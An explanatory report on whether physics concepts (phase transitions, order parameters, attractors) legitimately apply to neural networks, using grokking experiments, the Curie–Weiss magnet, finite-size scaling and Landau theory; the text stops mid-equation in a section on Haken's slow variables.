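# Phase transitions, attractors and order parameters in neural networks: what it would take to show that a representation qualifies

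## The three terms and where they could apply in a neural network

Phase transitions, order parameters and attractors are concepts from statistical physics and dynamical systems theory, which studies systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many parts, such as the loss of magnetism in iron above a certain temperature. An order parameter is a quantity whose value differs between the two phases, in this case the magnetization. An attractor is a set of states toward which a system moves from any nearby starting state. For example, a pendulum with friction comes to rest at its lowest point. Researchers now apply all three terms to artificial neural networks, and often to the patterns of activity inside them. In physics and dynamical systems theory, a system must meet certain conditions for each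 term to apply, and not every system does.

The terms entered neural network research through a model that did meet their definitions. Physicists describe magnets with the Ising model, a collection of "spins" that each point up or down. Marc Mézard recalls in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024) that in the 1970s they turned to spin glasses, in which some pairs of spins favour alignment and others oppose it, so the system can settle into many different arrangements. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, built a network of on-off neurons with the same mathematics. When the connections are symmetric, every change of state lowers a quantity called the energy, and the network moves from a partial or corrupted pattern to a nearby stored one. He called the stored memories attractors. There were earlier models of this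 kind, including some by Amari and Little that the Nobel Committee for Physics cites in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, then used spin-glass theory to calculate that a very large Hopfield network can recall up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Hopfield's simulations with 30 and 100 neurons had suggested 0.15. Today's deep networks come from another line of work, and Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, regards them as only loosely connected to Hopfield's, so the terms may not apply to them.

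### A network, its training and grokking

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and hidden states. The weights set the strength of the connections between units. They change during training and stay fixed when the network is in use. The hidden states are the values that the units between input and output take in response to a particular input. A training run starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. A seed, the number that initializes the random number generator, determines the starting weights and sometimes also which examples go into the training set. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. A set of such runs, called a seed ensemble, takes the place of the ensemble of states that a physicist averages over.

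One example is the small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a one-layer version of the transformer architecture used in current language models. Its task is addition modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it must return the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network trains on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs and is tested on the rest. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol rather than by its digits. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares such a task to a Sudoku, because the network has to fill in the blanks of a table from the entries it is given. Memorizing the given entries does not help it fill in the blanks.

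Accuracy on the training pairs soon reaches 100% while accuracy on the test pairs remains low, as is usual when a network has memorized its data. Test accuracy then climbs to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Nanda and colleagues saw this with all five seeds they plotted. Power and colleagues first reported this late generalization and named it grokking. In their best-known example, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 came close to perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do the same on the test data.

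The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues produced that curve without weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues, with a different network and task, found no grokking without weight decay or similar regularization. The amount of data matters even more. When Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects, using 25 to 30% of the table for training, 1% less data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two curves rise more or less together, so there is little grokking.

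Modular addition became the standard test case because the experiment runs on a single graphics processor and its solution is known. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the learned algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. The network places the numbers on circles and adds by rotating, so anyone who proposes an order parameter for this task can compare it with the mechanism. Delayed generalization also occurs outside modular addition. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no hidden units. Delayed generalization alone is therefore not evidence that a hidden representation has reorganized.

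### What counts as a representation

In this report, a representation is either a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information or a variable computed from that pattern. For example, the widest layer of the network for addition modulo 113 has 512 units, so each pair of inputs produces a vector of 512 numbers, which is a representation of the first kind.

The simplest variable to compute from the 512 activity values is a projection, which multiplies each value by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. The coefficients define a direction in the space of activity. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions along which a sine or cosine of the sum of the two inputs explains 93 to 98% of the projection's variance. For a Hopfield network, the natural variable is the overlap, which measures how well the current state agrees with a stored pattern.

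Other variables summarize the activity over many inputs. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, collect the hidden vectors that a trained network produces for a held-out set of pairs and compute the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which give the amount of variation along each principal direction. Their "spectral head-tail contrast" is

$$m = \log \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_5}{p_6 + \dots + p_d},$$

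where $p_j$ is the share of the variation in the $j$-th largest direction and $d$ the number of directions. It is large when a few directions carry most of the activity. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, work with the embeddings, the learned vectors that stand for the input symbols. Their toy network learns ordinary addition, and they ask how often two pairs of numbers with equal sums, such as 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, also have embeddings with equal sums. The fraction of such cases is their representation quality index. In one of their illustrations it is 0 for a network that has merely memorized and 0.6 for one that gets 90% of the unseen sums right.

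A projection has a value for each input, while the spectral contrast and the quality index have one for each trained network. These variables also depend on how they are computed. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found activity spread over all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to using the Fourier transform suited to addition, and reports that the transform suited to multiplication shows a few clean frequencies in the same kind of network. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime $p$, with zero left out, is equivalent to addition modulo $p-1$ after relabelling the numbers. A claim that "the representation" has become ordered is therefore incomplete unless the variable is specified.

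### A quantity, a set of states and an event

An order parameter is a quantity, an attractor is a set of states of a dynamical system, and a phase transition is a change that occurs in a family of systems as a control parameter varies. A control parameter is a quantity that the experimenter sets, such as the temperature of a magnet or the share of the table used for training. Strictly, a phase transition also requires infinitely many parts, since only in that limit can the relevant quantities become discontinuous or otherwise singular. A representation therefore cannot be a phase transition, but it can mark one, serve as the order parameter of one, or occupy an attractor, and none of these three claims implies another.

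A variable can mark a phase transition without being an order parameter. The heat capacity of iron peaks at the temperature where the magnetism disappears, but it passes through the same values on either side of the peak, so one cannot identify the phase from a single measurement of it, as one can from the magnetization. Bi and colleagues make a similar distinction for grokking. They accept test accuracy as a useful diagnostic but not as an order parameter, because it does not probe the network's internal geometry.

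An order parameter need not involve an attractor. Physicists calculate the magnetization of the Ising model from the probability of each arrangement of spins at a given temperature, without any rule for how the spins change over time. Bi and colleagues measure the spectral contrast on networks that process each input once, through two layers. Even if the contrast passed every test for an order parameter, it would not show whether a hidden state would return to its course after being disturbed.

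Attractors can occur without a phase transition. Hopfield gives the example of a particle that moves with friction in a potential with two minima. It comes to rest in one or the other, depending on where it starts. Both resting points are attractors, but the system is a single particle, so it doesn't have the many parts whose collective behaviour could change phase.

### Layer time, training time and generation time

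Calling something an attractor is a claim about how a system's state changes, and a language model's state changes in more than one sense. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes three "clocks" and writes each as a map from one state to the next.

| | One step | What evolves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer time | One layer of the network | The hidden states of all tokens | The weights and the input |
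| Training time | One update of the weights | The weights | The architecture and the training objective |
| Generation time | One new token | The text so far | The weights and the sampling temperature |

(Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) In layer time, the hidden states $x^{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$ become

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}_{\theta}(x^{\ell}),$$

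where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $f^{\ell}_{\theta}$ for the computation in the next layer. In training time the weights themselves move. In the plainest case, gradient descent, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

a step of size $\eta$ in the direction in which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls most steeply. In generation time the model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one at random and appends it to the text, which then becomes the new input. The sampling temperature sets how far the draw may stray from the most probable token. The three are nested: each new token requires a full run through the layers, and each training update changes the rule that the other two follow.

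A claim about one of these times does not carry over to the others. For example, the weights of a network that has grokked may sit in an attractor in training time, so that further training brings them back after a small disturbance, while its hidden states have no attractor in layer time. Farid also notes weaknesses in the analogy. A transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so a hidden state has no long run in which to settle. In training, the data and the step size usually change along the way. In generation time, the text only grows and never returns to an earlier state, so any loop found there is in the most recent tokens. Recurrent networks, including Hopfield's, avoid the problem with layer time because they apply the same weights at every step and can run for any number of steps.

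Training time is also easy to confuse with a control parameter. A grokking curve follows one network over training, whereas a phase transition in the sense above appears when systems at different settings are compared. Bi and colleagues make that comparison. Their control parameter is the fraction of the table used for training, and the modulus $p$ serves as the analogue of system size. They train 50 seeds at each setting for up to 40,000 steps and measure the spectral contrast in the final stretch of training. All 50 share one division of the data, so differences between them come from the initialization and the course of optimization. Liu and colleagues also vary the training fraction and report a threshold near 0.4 for their toy network. However, their four "phases" (comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion) are regions in a map of learning rates and weight decay, sorted by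 whether and how soon a network reaches 90% accuracy on training and unseen data. A cut-off like this creates borders on the map even if every underlying quantity varies smoothly.

Other recent work places the transition in training time. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the term to a change in effective dimension, which is estimated from bursts in the gradients. This dimension rises continuously during training, crossing a baseline near 1.0 and ending at about 1.2. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the modulus as system size, as Bi and colleagues do, but looks for the transition at a particular epoch and studies how much that epoch varies between runs, depending on the modulus. Both may describe something real about how networks learn. Physics has notions of transition for systems that change in time, but these have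 their own conditions, and a rise during training does not show that they are met.

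## What a phase transition requires

The Curie–Weiss magnet is one of the simplest models with a phase transition. It is an Ising model in which every spin interacts equally with every other, regardless of distance. No real magnet works this way, but the model has an exact solution, which *Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) derives in detail. We can use this solution to calculate how an infinite system behaves and how much of that behavior can appear in a finite one.

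### The free energy of the Curie–Weiss magnet

Each of the $N$ spins $s_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the magnetization $m$ is their average. The energy is

$$E = -\frac{J}{2N}\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^2 - h\sum_i s_i = -N\left(\frac{J}{2}m^2 + hm\right).$$

The positive constant $J$ is the strength of the coupling, which favours alignment. The external magnetic field $h$ is the conjugate field of $m$, which means it acts directly on the magnetization. The number of pairs grows as $N^2$, so the coupling has to shrink as $1/N$ to keep the total energy proportional to $N$, as the course notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) explain. Without this scaling, the temperature at which the magnetization disappears would rise with every added spin, and there would be no fixed transition. Likewise, a claim about the large-size limit of a neural network has to specify what grows and how everything else scales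 with it.

At temperature $T$, measured in units of energy, an arrangement of spins has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Aligned arrangements have the lowest energy, but there are far more mixed ones. With 100 spins, only one arrangement has $m=1$, while about $10^{29}$ have $m=0$. For large $N$ the number of arrangements with magnetization $m$ is roughly $e^{Ns(m)}$, where

$$s(m) = -\frac{1+m}{2}\ln\frac{1+m}{2} - \frac{1-m}{2}\ln\frac{1-m}{2}$$

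is the entropy per spin. Multiplying this number by the probability of each arrangement gives

$$P(m) \propto e^{-Nf(m)/T}, \qquad f(m) = -\frac{J}{2}m^2 - hm - T\,s(m).$$

The function $f(m)$ is the free energy per spin at magnetization $m$. Its minima are the most probable magnetizations, and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{Jm+h}{T}\right).$$

Kochmański and colleagues derive the same condition in a different way, by turning the sum over all $2^N$ arrangements into an integral over one auxiliary variable. For large $N$, only the largest value of the integrand matters.

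Without a field, $m=0$ always satisfies the condition. If $T$ is above $J$, it is the only solution. If $T$ is below $J$, the curve $\tanh(Jm/T)$ is steeper than the line $m$ at $m=0$ and crosses it at two other points, $+m_0$ and $-m_0$. The free energy then has its minima at these two points and a maximum at zero. The critical temperature $T_c$ is therefore $J$.

For $J=1$, $h=0$ and $T=0.9$, solving the condition numerically gives $m_0 \approx 0.525$. The free energy per spin is about $0.0082\,T$ higher at $m=0$ than at $m_0$. The magnet has to pass through $m=0$ to go from mostly up to mostly down, so it has to cross a free-energy barrier of about $0.0082N\,T$, which is $0.8\,T$ for 100 spins and $8\,T$ for 1,000. Leaving aside corrections that do not grow with $N$, a magnetization near 0.525 is 2.3 times as probable as one near zero for 100 spins, and about 3,500 times as probable for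 1,000. The smaller magnet therefore changes sign easily, while the larger one spends nearly all its time either mostly up or mostly down.

### Why a finite magnet has no singularity

The partition function $Z_N$ is the sum of $e^{-E/T}$ over all arrangements, and the free energy of the whole magnet is $F_N = -T\ln Z_N$. The derivatives of $F_N$ give the quantities that physicists measure, such as the average magnetization per spin, $-\frac{1}{N}\,\partial F_N/\partial h$. For a finite magnet, $Z_N$ is a finite sum of positive exponentials that each vary smoothly with temperature and field. The sum is therefore smooth and never zero, so its logarithm is smooth, and neither $F_N$ nor any of its derivatives can have a jump or kink at any positive temperature.

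In an infinite magnet the free energy per spin is the value of $f(m)$ at its lowest minimum. The function $f(m)$ is itself smooth, but its lowest value need not vary smoothly when two minima compete. At $T=0.9$ a small upward field lowers the minimum at $+0.525$ and raises the one at $-0.525$, and a downward field does the reverse. The lowest value therefore changes as $-0.525\,|h|$, with a kink at $h=0$. In a large but finite magnet both minima contribute to $Z_N$, which rounds off the kink. For a weak field the average magnetization is then approximately

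$$\langle m\rangle \approx m_0\tanh\left(\frac{N m_0 h}{T}\right),$$

which is smooth for every finite $N$ but gets steeper at $h=0$ as $N$ grows.

For the same reason, the order in which one takes the limits matters. Without a field, reversing all the spins leaves the energy unchanged, so each arrangement is exactly as probable as its mirror image and the average magnetization of a finite magnet is zero at every temperature. Making the magnet larger does not change this. If one instead keeps a small upward field on, lets $N$ go to infinity and only then removes the field, the average at $T=0.9$ is 0.525:

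$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\lim_{h\to 0^+}\langle m\rangle = 0, \qquad \lim_{h\to 0^+}\lim_{N\to\infty}\langle m\rangle = m_0.$$

Physicists define spontaneous magnetization by first letting the number of spins go to infinity and then reducing the field to zero. The effect of this order is already visible at moderate sizes. With 1,000 spins, a field of 0.01 gives an average magnetization above 0.5, while a field of 0.0001 gives only about 0.03. With a million spins, even the weaker field gives about 0.53. Averaging over training seeds can mislead in the same way as averaging the magnetization without a field. If half of the training runs end with a positive value of some variable and half with a negative one, the average is zero even though every run has become ordered.

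The argument requires a probability of the form $e^{-\Lambda s(m)}$, but not spins. Here $m$ is a large-scale variable, $s(m)$ is a fixed function of it (not the entropy above), and $\Lambda$ is a number that can grow without limit. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive such a distribution for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Their control parameter is the amount of training data. Their $\Lambda$ is the length of the input sequence times a factor by which they scale down the weights and the noise, and fluctuations around a minimum shrink as $1/\sqrt{\Lambda}$.

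### First-order transitions, continuous transitions and crossovers

Hohm classifies phase transitions by the lowest-order derivative of the equilibrium free energy that does not exist at the transition. The Curie–Weiss magnet can show each common kind of transition, or a crossover, depending on what one varies.

At a first-order transition, a first derivative of the free energy jumps. In the magnet below $T_c$, the magnetization jumps when the field passes through zero. At $T=0.9$ it goes from $-0.525$ to $+0.525$ because the other minimum of the free energy becomes the lower one. The old minimum still exists, so the old state can persist as a metastable state. Kochmański and colleagues derive the field at which that state loses its stability. For $J=1$ and $T=0.9$, their formula gives a field of about 0.0215 against the magnetization. The magnet may therefore switch at different field values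 when the field is slowly raised and when it is slowly lowered, an effect called hysteresis.

In a finite system the jump becomes a steep rise. For the magnet, the width of this rise in field is about $T/(Nm_0)$, which shrinks as $1/N$ and is 0.0017 for 1,000 spins. A histogram of $m$ near the transition has two peaks, and the valley between them deepens as the system grows. Two peaks at a single size are weak evidence of a phase transition, because even the 100-spin magnet has them, though it easily crosses the barrier between them.

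At a continuous transition the first derivatives do not jump, but a higher derivative is singular. The magnet has one at $T_c$ when the field is zero. For small $m$ and $J=1$,

$$f(m) \approx -T\ln 2 + \frac{T-1}{2}m^2 + \frac{T}{12}m^4.$$

As the temperature falls through $T_c = 1$, the coefficient of $m^2$ changes sign and the single minimum at zero splits into two, which move apart gradually. At the transition the free energy is almost flat around zero, so a very small field has a large effect. Above $T_c$ the susceptibility is $1/(T-1)$, which is 10 at $T=1.1$ and 100 at $T=1.01$. Kochmański and colleagues find that the heat capacity per spin drops abruptly by 3/2 (in units of Boltzmann's constant) as the magnet warms through $T_c$.

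A finite magnet has none of these singularities, but it shows how they develop. The table gives the typical size of the magnetization (root mean square) with $J=1$ and no field, calculated from the probabilities above.

| Temperature | 100 spins | 10,000 spins | Trend for large $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=2$ | 0.14 | 0.014 | Falls as $N^{-1/2}$ |
| $T=1$ | 0.34 | 0.11 | Falls as $N^{-1/4}$ |
| $T=0.9$ | 0.49 | 0.52 | Levels off at 0.525 |

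At 100 spins, these could be three points on a smooth curve, but they change differently as the system grows. Far above $T_c$, the magnetization is only the random imbalance of nearly independent spins and shrinks as spins are added. Below $T_c$, it stays nonzero however many are added. At $T_c$, the susceptibility calculated from the fluctuations, $N\langle m^2\rangle/T$, grows as $\sqrt{N}$.

A crossover is a change between regimes in which every derivative stays finite at all sizes. The magnet undergoes a crossover when its temperature changes in a weak, constant field. With $h=0.01$ and infinitely many spins, the magnetization is about 0.10 at $T=1.1$, 0.31 at $T=1$ and 0.56 at $T=0.9$. It grows more than fivefold over this narrow range without a singularity. As the number of spins increases, the curve approaches a fixed shape instead of becoming steeper.

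Crossovers can be hard to recognize, because the field that removes the transition may be too weak to notice. At $T=1$, a field of 0.0001 produces a magnetization of about 0.07 in an infinite magnet. In a magnet of 100 spins, random fluctuations are five times as large as this magnetization, and they remain larger than it up to roughly 70,000 spins. In magnets smaller than that, measurements would closely follow the trend of a true continuous transition. Neural networks may well have an equivalent field, since data, architecture and initialization can all slightly favour one outcome over another.

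The three kinds of change also differ in how much warning precedes them. Lavie and colleagues point out that the free energy flattens before a continuous transition, so fluctuations grow and could in principle serve as a signal. Before a first-order transition, the old minimum can remain stable until the switch, and the order parameter may show no such signal. A crossover may involve a gradual change that can be tracked, but it has no singular point.

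### Critical exponents and universality

Near a continuous transition, many quantities follow power laws in the distance from the critical point, $t=(T-T_c)/T_c$. The powers are called critical exponents. For the Curie–Weiss magnet,

$$m \sim |t|^{1/2}, \qquad \chi \sim |t|^{-1}, \qquad m \sim h^{1/3} \text{ at } T=T_c,$$

where $\chi$ is the susceptibility. The square root follows from the expansion of $f(m)$ above, by balancing the $m^2$ term against the $m^4$ term.

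In real magnets, the measured exponent for the magnetization is near 0.325, according to *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman, 2004). The value of 1/2 comes from mean-field theory, in which each spin responds only to the average of all the others. That is exact for the Curie–Weiss magnet because every spin interacts with every other. In an ordinary magnet, spins interact mostly with their neighbours, and fluctuations spread from one to the next. The correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins are aligned more than chance would give, diverges at the critical point, so the fluctuations that mean-field theory ignores become important where the exponent is measured.

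When the correlation length is very large, most microscopic details stop mattering, and the exponents depend only on a few general features, such as the dimension of space, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions. Systems that share these features have the same exponents, even when they are as different as a magnet and a fluid at its liquid–gas critical point. Physicists call this universality and explain it with the renormalization group, a procedure that Hohm describes for the Ising model. One repeatedly sums over some of the spins and works out the effective couplings among those that remain. At a critical point these couplings approach a fixed point, and many different starting models lead to the same fixed point.

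A set of exponents that matched a known universality class would be strong evidence that a neural network undergoes a continuous transition, particularly if someone had predicted them beforehand. An exponent of 1/2 alone would be much weaker evidence, because any smooth free energy with the same symmetry and a positive $m^4$ term produces it, as does a common type of bifurcation in a system with only one variable.

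### Do finite systems undergo phase transitions?

Hohm gives the example of water in a bucket, which freezes although it contains only about $10^{25}$ molecules. Strictly, the definition excludes the phenomenon that physicists introduced it to describe. Philosophers of physics have argued about this for more than two decades. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) sets out the argument that started the debate: real systems are finite and display phase transitions, but statistical mechanics produces singularities only in infinite systems, so it seems unable to describe phase transitions at all. Some philosophers and physicists have concluded that phase transitions are emergent in a strong sense and do not reduce to the behaviour of the parts.

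Craig Callender rejects equating phase transitions with singularities. Thermodynamics represents them that way, but he doesn't think this gives statistical mechanics a reason to do the same. The free energy of a real system is smooth, but close enough to singular to produce the behaviour we observe. On this account, physicists use the infinite system for convenience, because they can't solve realistic finite systems exactly.

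Batterman replies that we need the infinite idealization in order to understand finite systems. The physicist Leo Kadanoff held that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". Many physicists agree and add that real systems approximate the infinite one. Batterman finds these two claims hard to reconcile, because the theorem about finite sums implies that a finite system has no phase transition. In most approximations, the finite cases approach the limiting case smoothly. Here the limit is singular, and the limiting behaviour differs in kind, because every finite system has an analytic free energy and the infinite one does not. Batterman compares this to a drop breaking off from a tap, where the equations of fluid dynamics develop a singularity that helps to explain how a real drop, made of finitely many molecules, separates.

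Jeremy Butterfield takes a position between the two in *Less is Different* (2011). He accepts that the strictly new behaviour appears only in the large-size limit, but argues that one can deduce it from statistical mechanics by taking that limit, so emergence and reduction are compatible. Large finite systems already show a weaker form of the behaviour, which is the form that physically exists. He also notes that most systems have no well-defined large-size limit, and that some physicists have developed definitions of phase transitions that don't require one.

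It is harder to say which finite systems undergo phase transitions. Paul Mainwood proposed that a finite system does so if the free energy of its infinite counterpart is singular. Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta take up this idea in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011). Taken literally, it would mean that even a magnet of four spins undergoes a phase transition. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) uses finite-size scaling to define when a finite system is large, and treats phase transitions in such systems as "incipient singularities".

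The dispute is mainly about explanation. Callender, Batterman and Butterfield would all expect the same curves from a magnet of 1,000 spins, and none of their positions would justify inferring a transition from a steep curve at a single size. In practice, physicists judge a finite system by how its behavior changes with size, as in the table above. For a neural network, it may also be unclear what the infinite counterpart is. Width, depth, the amount of data and the size of the task can all grow, separately or together, and a change may sharpen when they grow in one way but stay smooth when they grow in another. Bi and colleagues use the modulus as system size, so their result holds only for that choice.

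### Systems out of equilibrium

The free energy of the magnet comes from a known formula for the probability of each arrangement, $e^{-E/T}$. A system out of equilibrium generally has no such formula, so one has to work out which states it occupies in the long run from the rules for how its state changes. Neural network training is usually such a system, because the rule for updating the weights does not generally lead to a distribution known in advance. Lavie and colleagues instead study the Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible network given the training data. This gives them a free energy, but they note that finding the most probable attention pattern does not show that an optimizer reaches it.

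Out of equilibrium, $e^{-E/T}$ is replaced by the stationary distribution, the distribution over states that the rules leave unchanged. A phase transition is then a singular change in averages over this distribution as a control parameter varies, again in the large-size limit. In some models one can also compute the negative logarithm of the stationary probability, divided by the number of components, and use it in place of $f(m)$.

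A simple epidemic is an example. Each infected individual recovers at rate 1 and infects randomly chosen others at a total rate $\lambda$, and those who recover can catch the disease again. In an infinite population the infected fraction $\rho$ obeys

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \lambda\rho(1-\rho) - \rho.$$

The disease dies out when $\lambda$ is below 1. Above 1, the infected fraction settles at $\rho = 1-1/\lambda$, which is a third of the population when $\lambda=1.5$. This fraction is an order parameter that rises continuously from zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so its exponent is 1, compared with 1/2 for the Curie–Weiss magnet. If individuals infect only their neighbours along a line, the exponent is about 0.28, and many other models share that value.

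The state with no infected individuals is an absorbing state, which the system can enter but never leave. A finite population is certain to reach it eventually, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so its long-run infected fraction is always zero. The transition shows in the typical time to extinction. Below the threshold, this time grows only as the logarithm of the population size $N$. At $\lambda=1.5$ it grows roughly as $e^{0.072N}$, where the exponent is about 7 for 100 individuals and 72 for 1,000. One therefore has to let the population size go to infinity before the time does, much as one removes the field from a magnet only after making the magnet infinitely large.

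Time matters in the same way for a network in training. Grokking takes longer with less data, so the smallest training fraction at which a network appears to generalize depends partly on when the experimenter stops training. Treating that fraction as a critical point would require showing that it doesn't change in longer runs.

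## What makes a variable an order parameter

Most properties of a magnet change with temperature, and several behave unusually near the critical point, yet physicists describe the transition by the magnetization. They have no official checklist for this choice, but four requirements capture how they use the term:

1. The variable has a definite value in the large-size limit.
2. It separates the phases, either because it is zero in one and nonzero in the other or because it jumps between them.
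3. It has a conjugate field and therefore a susceptibility.
4. One can write the free energy as a function of it, because the other degrees of freedom settle to values that it determines.

### The requirements in magnets and fluids

An order parameter should settle to a definite value as the system grows. The magnetization does this because it averages over all the spins, so its fluctuations shrink as the magnet grows, while a single spin can still flip between $+1$ and $-1$. Below $T_c$ the magnetization can take either of two values, but a large magnet stays at one of them. Similarly, as a neural network or its task grows, runs that differ only in their random seed should converge on one value of the variable, or on a few values that correspond to equivalent outcomes. If the spread stays equally wide at every size, the average over seeds does not describe a typical network.

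The magnetization separates the phases clearly because of a symmetry. Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged but changes the sign of $m$. Above $T_c$ the state of the magnet has the same symmetry, so $m$ must be zero. Below $T_c$ the magnet settles into a state without this symmetry, mostly up or mostly down, and physicists say that the symmetry is broken. No such symmetry relates a liquid to a gas, and neither has a density of zero. Density qualifies because it jumps between the phases. At 100 °C and normal pressure, liquid water is about 1,600 times as dense as steam. But without a symmetry, the boundary between the phases can end. Above about 218 atmospheres, the density of water falls smoothly from liquid-like to steam-like values as it is heated.

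A uniform field is conjugate to the magnetization but not to every order parameter. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins prefer to point in opposite directions. The order parameter is the staggered magnetization, which is the average spin after reversing the sign of every second spin in a chessboard pattern. Its conjugate field alternates in the same pattern. Such a field is hard to produce in a laboratory, but one can add it to the energy and calculate the response, which diverges at the transition. The response to a uniform field stays finite. So the strength of a variable's response to a disturbance is little evidence for or against its being an order parameter, unless the disturbance is conjugate to the variable.

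In equilibrium the fluctuations provide a check, because they determine the susceptibility:

$$\chi = \frac{N}{T}\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle m\rangle^2\right).$$

If the measured response to a weak push differs from this value, either the push was not the conjugate field or the system is not in equilibrium. In a neural network, one can imitate a field by adding a term to the loss or a vector to the hidden states, but one must still show that the added term or vector is conjugate to the chosen variable.

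To write the free energy as a function of $m$, one sums over all arrangements $s$ with that magnetization:

$$F_N(m) = -T\ln\sum_{s:\,m(s)=m} e^{-E(s)/T}.$$

The same formula exists for any variable, including a useless one. It is informative when its minima correspond to the phases and $m$ fixes the other large-scale properties. In a large Curie–Weiss magnet without a field, the energy per spin is $-Jm^2/2$ and the average product of two different spins is $m^2$, so both follow from $m$. If spins interact only with their neighbours, $m$ alone doesn't fix these properties. At low temperature, a magnetization of zero can mean that half of the magnet points up and the other half down, with a wall between them. Physicists then use the magnetization of each small region as a function of position.

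This last requirement means that two neural networks with the same value of the variable should also have the same test error and other large-scale properties. The spectral contrast of Bi and colleagues would have to meet it, as would the overall size of the weights, another common candidate.

### Landau's expansion

In 1937 the physicist Lev Landau proposed expanding the free energy near a transition in powers of the order parameter and keeping every term that the symmetry allows. For a magnet this gives

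$$f(m) = f_0 + a(T-T_c)m^2 + bm^4 - hm,$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$. Without a field, $f(m)$ has to equal $f(-m)$, which rules out all odd powers. The field breaks the symmetry and contributes the linear term. For $h=0$, the minimum is at $m=0$ above $T_c$ and at

$$m = \pm\sqrt{\frac{a(T_c-T)}{2b}}$$

below it. With the coefficients of the Curie–Weiss magnet, this formula gives 0.174 at $T=0.99$, where the exact value is 0.173. At $T=0.9$ it gives 0.577 instead of 0.525, because the omitted higher powers matter more further from the transition.

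If no symmetry forbids it, there will generally be a cubic term as well. Suppose that

$$f(m) = f_0 + rm^2 - cm^3 + bm^4,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are positive and $r$ decreases as one changes the control parameter. A second minimum appears away from zero, and at $r=c^2/4b$ it becomes as deep as the one at zero. The equilibrium value of $m$ then jumps from 0 to $c/2b$. This is a first-order transition. A symmetric free energy can also produce a jump if the coefficient of $m^4$ is negative and a positive $m^6$ term keeps $m$ finite.

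Without a symmetry, the expansion usually has a linear term too, which acts like a field. Reaching a continuous transition then requires adjusting two quantities so that the linear and quadratic terms vanish together. (Redefining the zero of $m$ removes the cubic term.) This is why a fluid has its critical point at one particular combination of temperature and pressure, while a magnet in zero field needs only the right temperature. Experiments on neural networks often vary a single control parameter, such as the training fraction. Based on Landau's expansion, we should expect a jump or a crossover unless something removes the linear term. Anyone who claims a continuous transition in a network should therefore be able to name the symmetry or other constraint that makes it possible.

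The constraint need not be a symmetry. In the epidemic model, infected and healthy individuals are not interchangeable, but the disease cannot arise in a population where nobody has it, so the equation for the infected fraction has no constant term. If healthy individuals can catch the disease from outside at a small rate $h$, the infected fraction below the threshold is roughly $h/(1-\lambda)$ instead of zero, and the transition becomes a crossover. The outside rate $h$ is the conjugate field, and the susceptibility $1/(1-\lambda)$ diverges at $\lambda=1$.

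Symmetry can also suggest which variables to use. Lavie and colleagues study an attention layer that learns to copy the preceding token. Its attention pattern is a matrix $G$, whose entry $G_{ab}$ is the weight that position $a$ gives to position $b$ in a sequence of length $L$. Because the task treats positions alike under permutation, they assume that

$$G_{ab} = \frac{\hat c_1}{L} + \frac{\hat c_G}{\sqrt L}\,G^*_{ab},$$

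where $G^*_{ab}$ is 1 if $b$ is the position just before $a$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\hat c_1$ measures evenly spread attention, and $\hat c_G$ measures correct copying. For a sequence of 100 tokens, this replaces 10,000 numbers with two, and Lavie and colleagues then calculate the free energy as a function of those two.

### Haken's slow variables

The physicist Hermann Haken, who worked on lasers, gave the term "order parameter" a dynamical meaning. Near an instability, one variable or a few change slowly while all the others relax quickly. The fast variables then follow the slow ones, which Haken called the slaving principle. Two equations are enough to show it:

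$$\frac{du}{dt} = \lambda u - us, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -\gamma s + u^2,$$

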